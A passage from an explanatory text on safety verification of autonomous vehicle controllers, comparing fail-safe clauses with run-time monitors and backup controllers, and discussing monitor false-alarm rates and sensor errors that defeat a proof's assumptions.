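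The other remedy is a run-time monitor like those Mitsch describes, with a backup controller to take over. In a version Ammann describes, called the black-box simplex architecture, the advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler backup could still rescue the system. This condition is easier to state than safety in general, and checking it requires looking only about two steps ahead.

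| What goes wrong | Fail-safe clause | Run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports a distance of 6 | Stops the vehicle | Detects it with a range check |
| The image is unlike any road scene | Nobody can write the clause | May detect it, with misses and false alarms |
| The wheels slip on a wet road | Does not apply, because the reading is normal | Detects it one step later, perhaps too late |
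| The sensor reports 3 cells when none is free | Does not apply | Detects it if another measurement disagrees |

A fail-safe clause is better when the domain can be written as a formula, because a proof can then cover every input in advance. A monitor can also respond to failures that don't show up in any single input, but only after they have begun.

### Who verifies the monitor?

A monitor is also a program, and its specification is to raise an alarm whenever the system leaves the domain. If the domain is an interval, this takes a few lines of code and a short proof. But a monitor for "normal road scenes" is usually another trained network, and verifying it requires the missing definition of a normal road scene.

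Testing can measure such a monitor's errors, but those errors must be very rare. A monitor that checks 20 images a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them stops the car about every five seconds. If engineers make it less sensitive, it misses more real departures. An attacker who knows how it works can also search for inputs it accepts as normal.

The monitor can avoid this problem by making an easier check, namely whether the measured distance is within a fixed tolerance of the distance the model predicted from the last move. This check is an ordinary formula, so a proof can treat the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system, as Ammann proposes for physical applications.

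The proof then assumes that every dangerous departure from the model shows up in the measurements in time for the backup to act. A sensor that always overstates the distance to the obstacle by two cells breaks this assumption, because its readings still shrink exactly as predicted while the vehicle approaches. A second sensor of a different kind would expose the error. Engineers have to test whether fog, dirt or an attacker could mislead both sensors at once.
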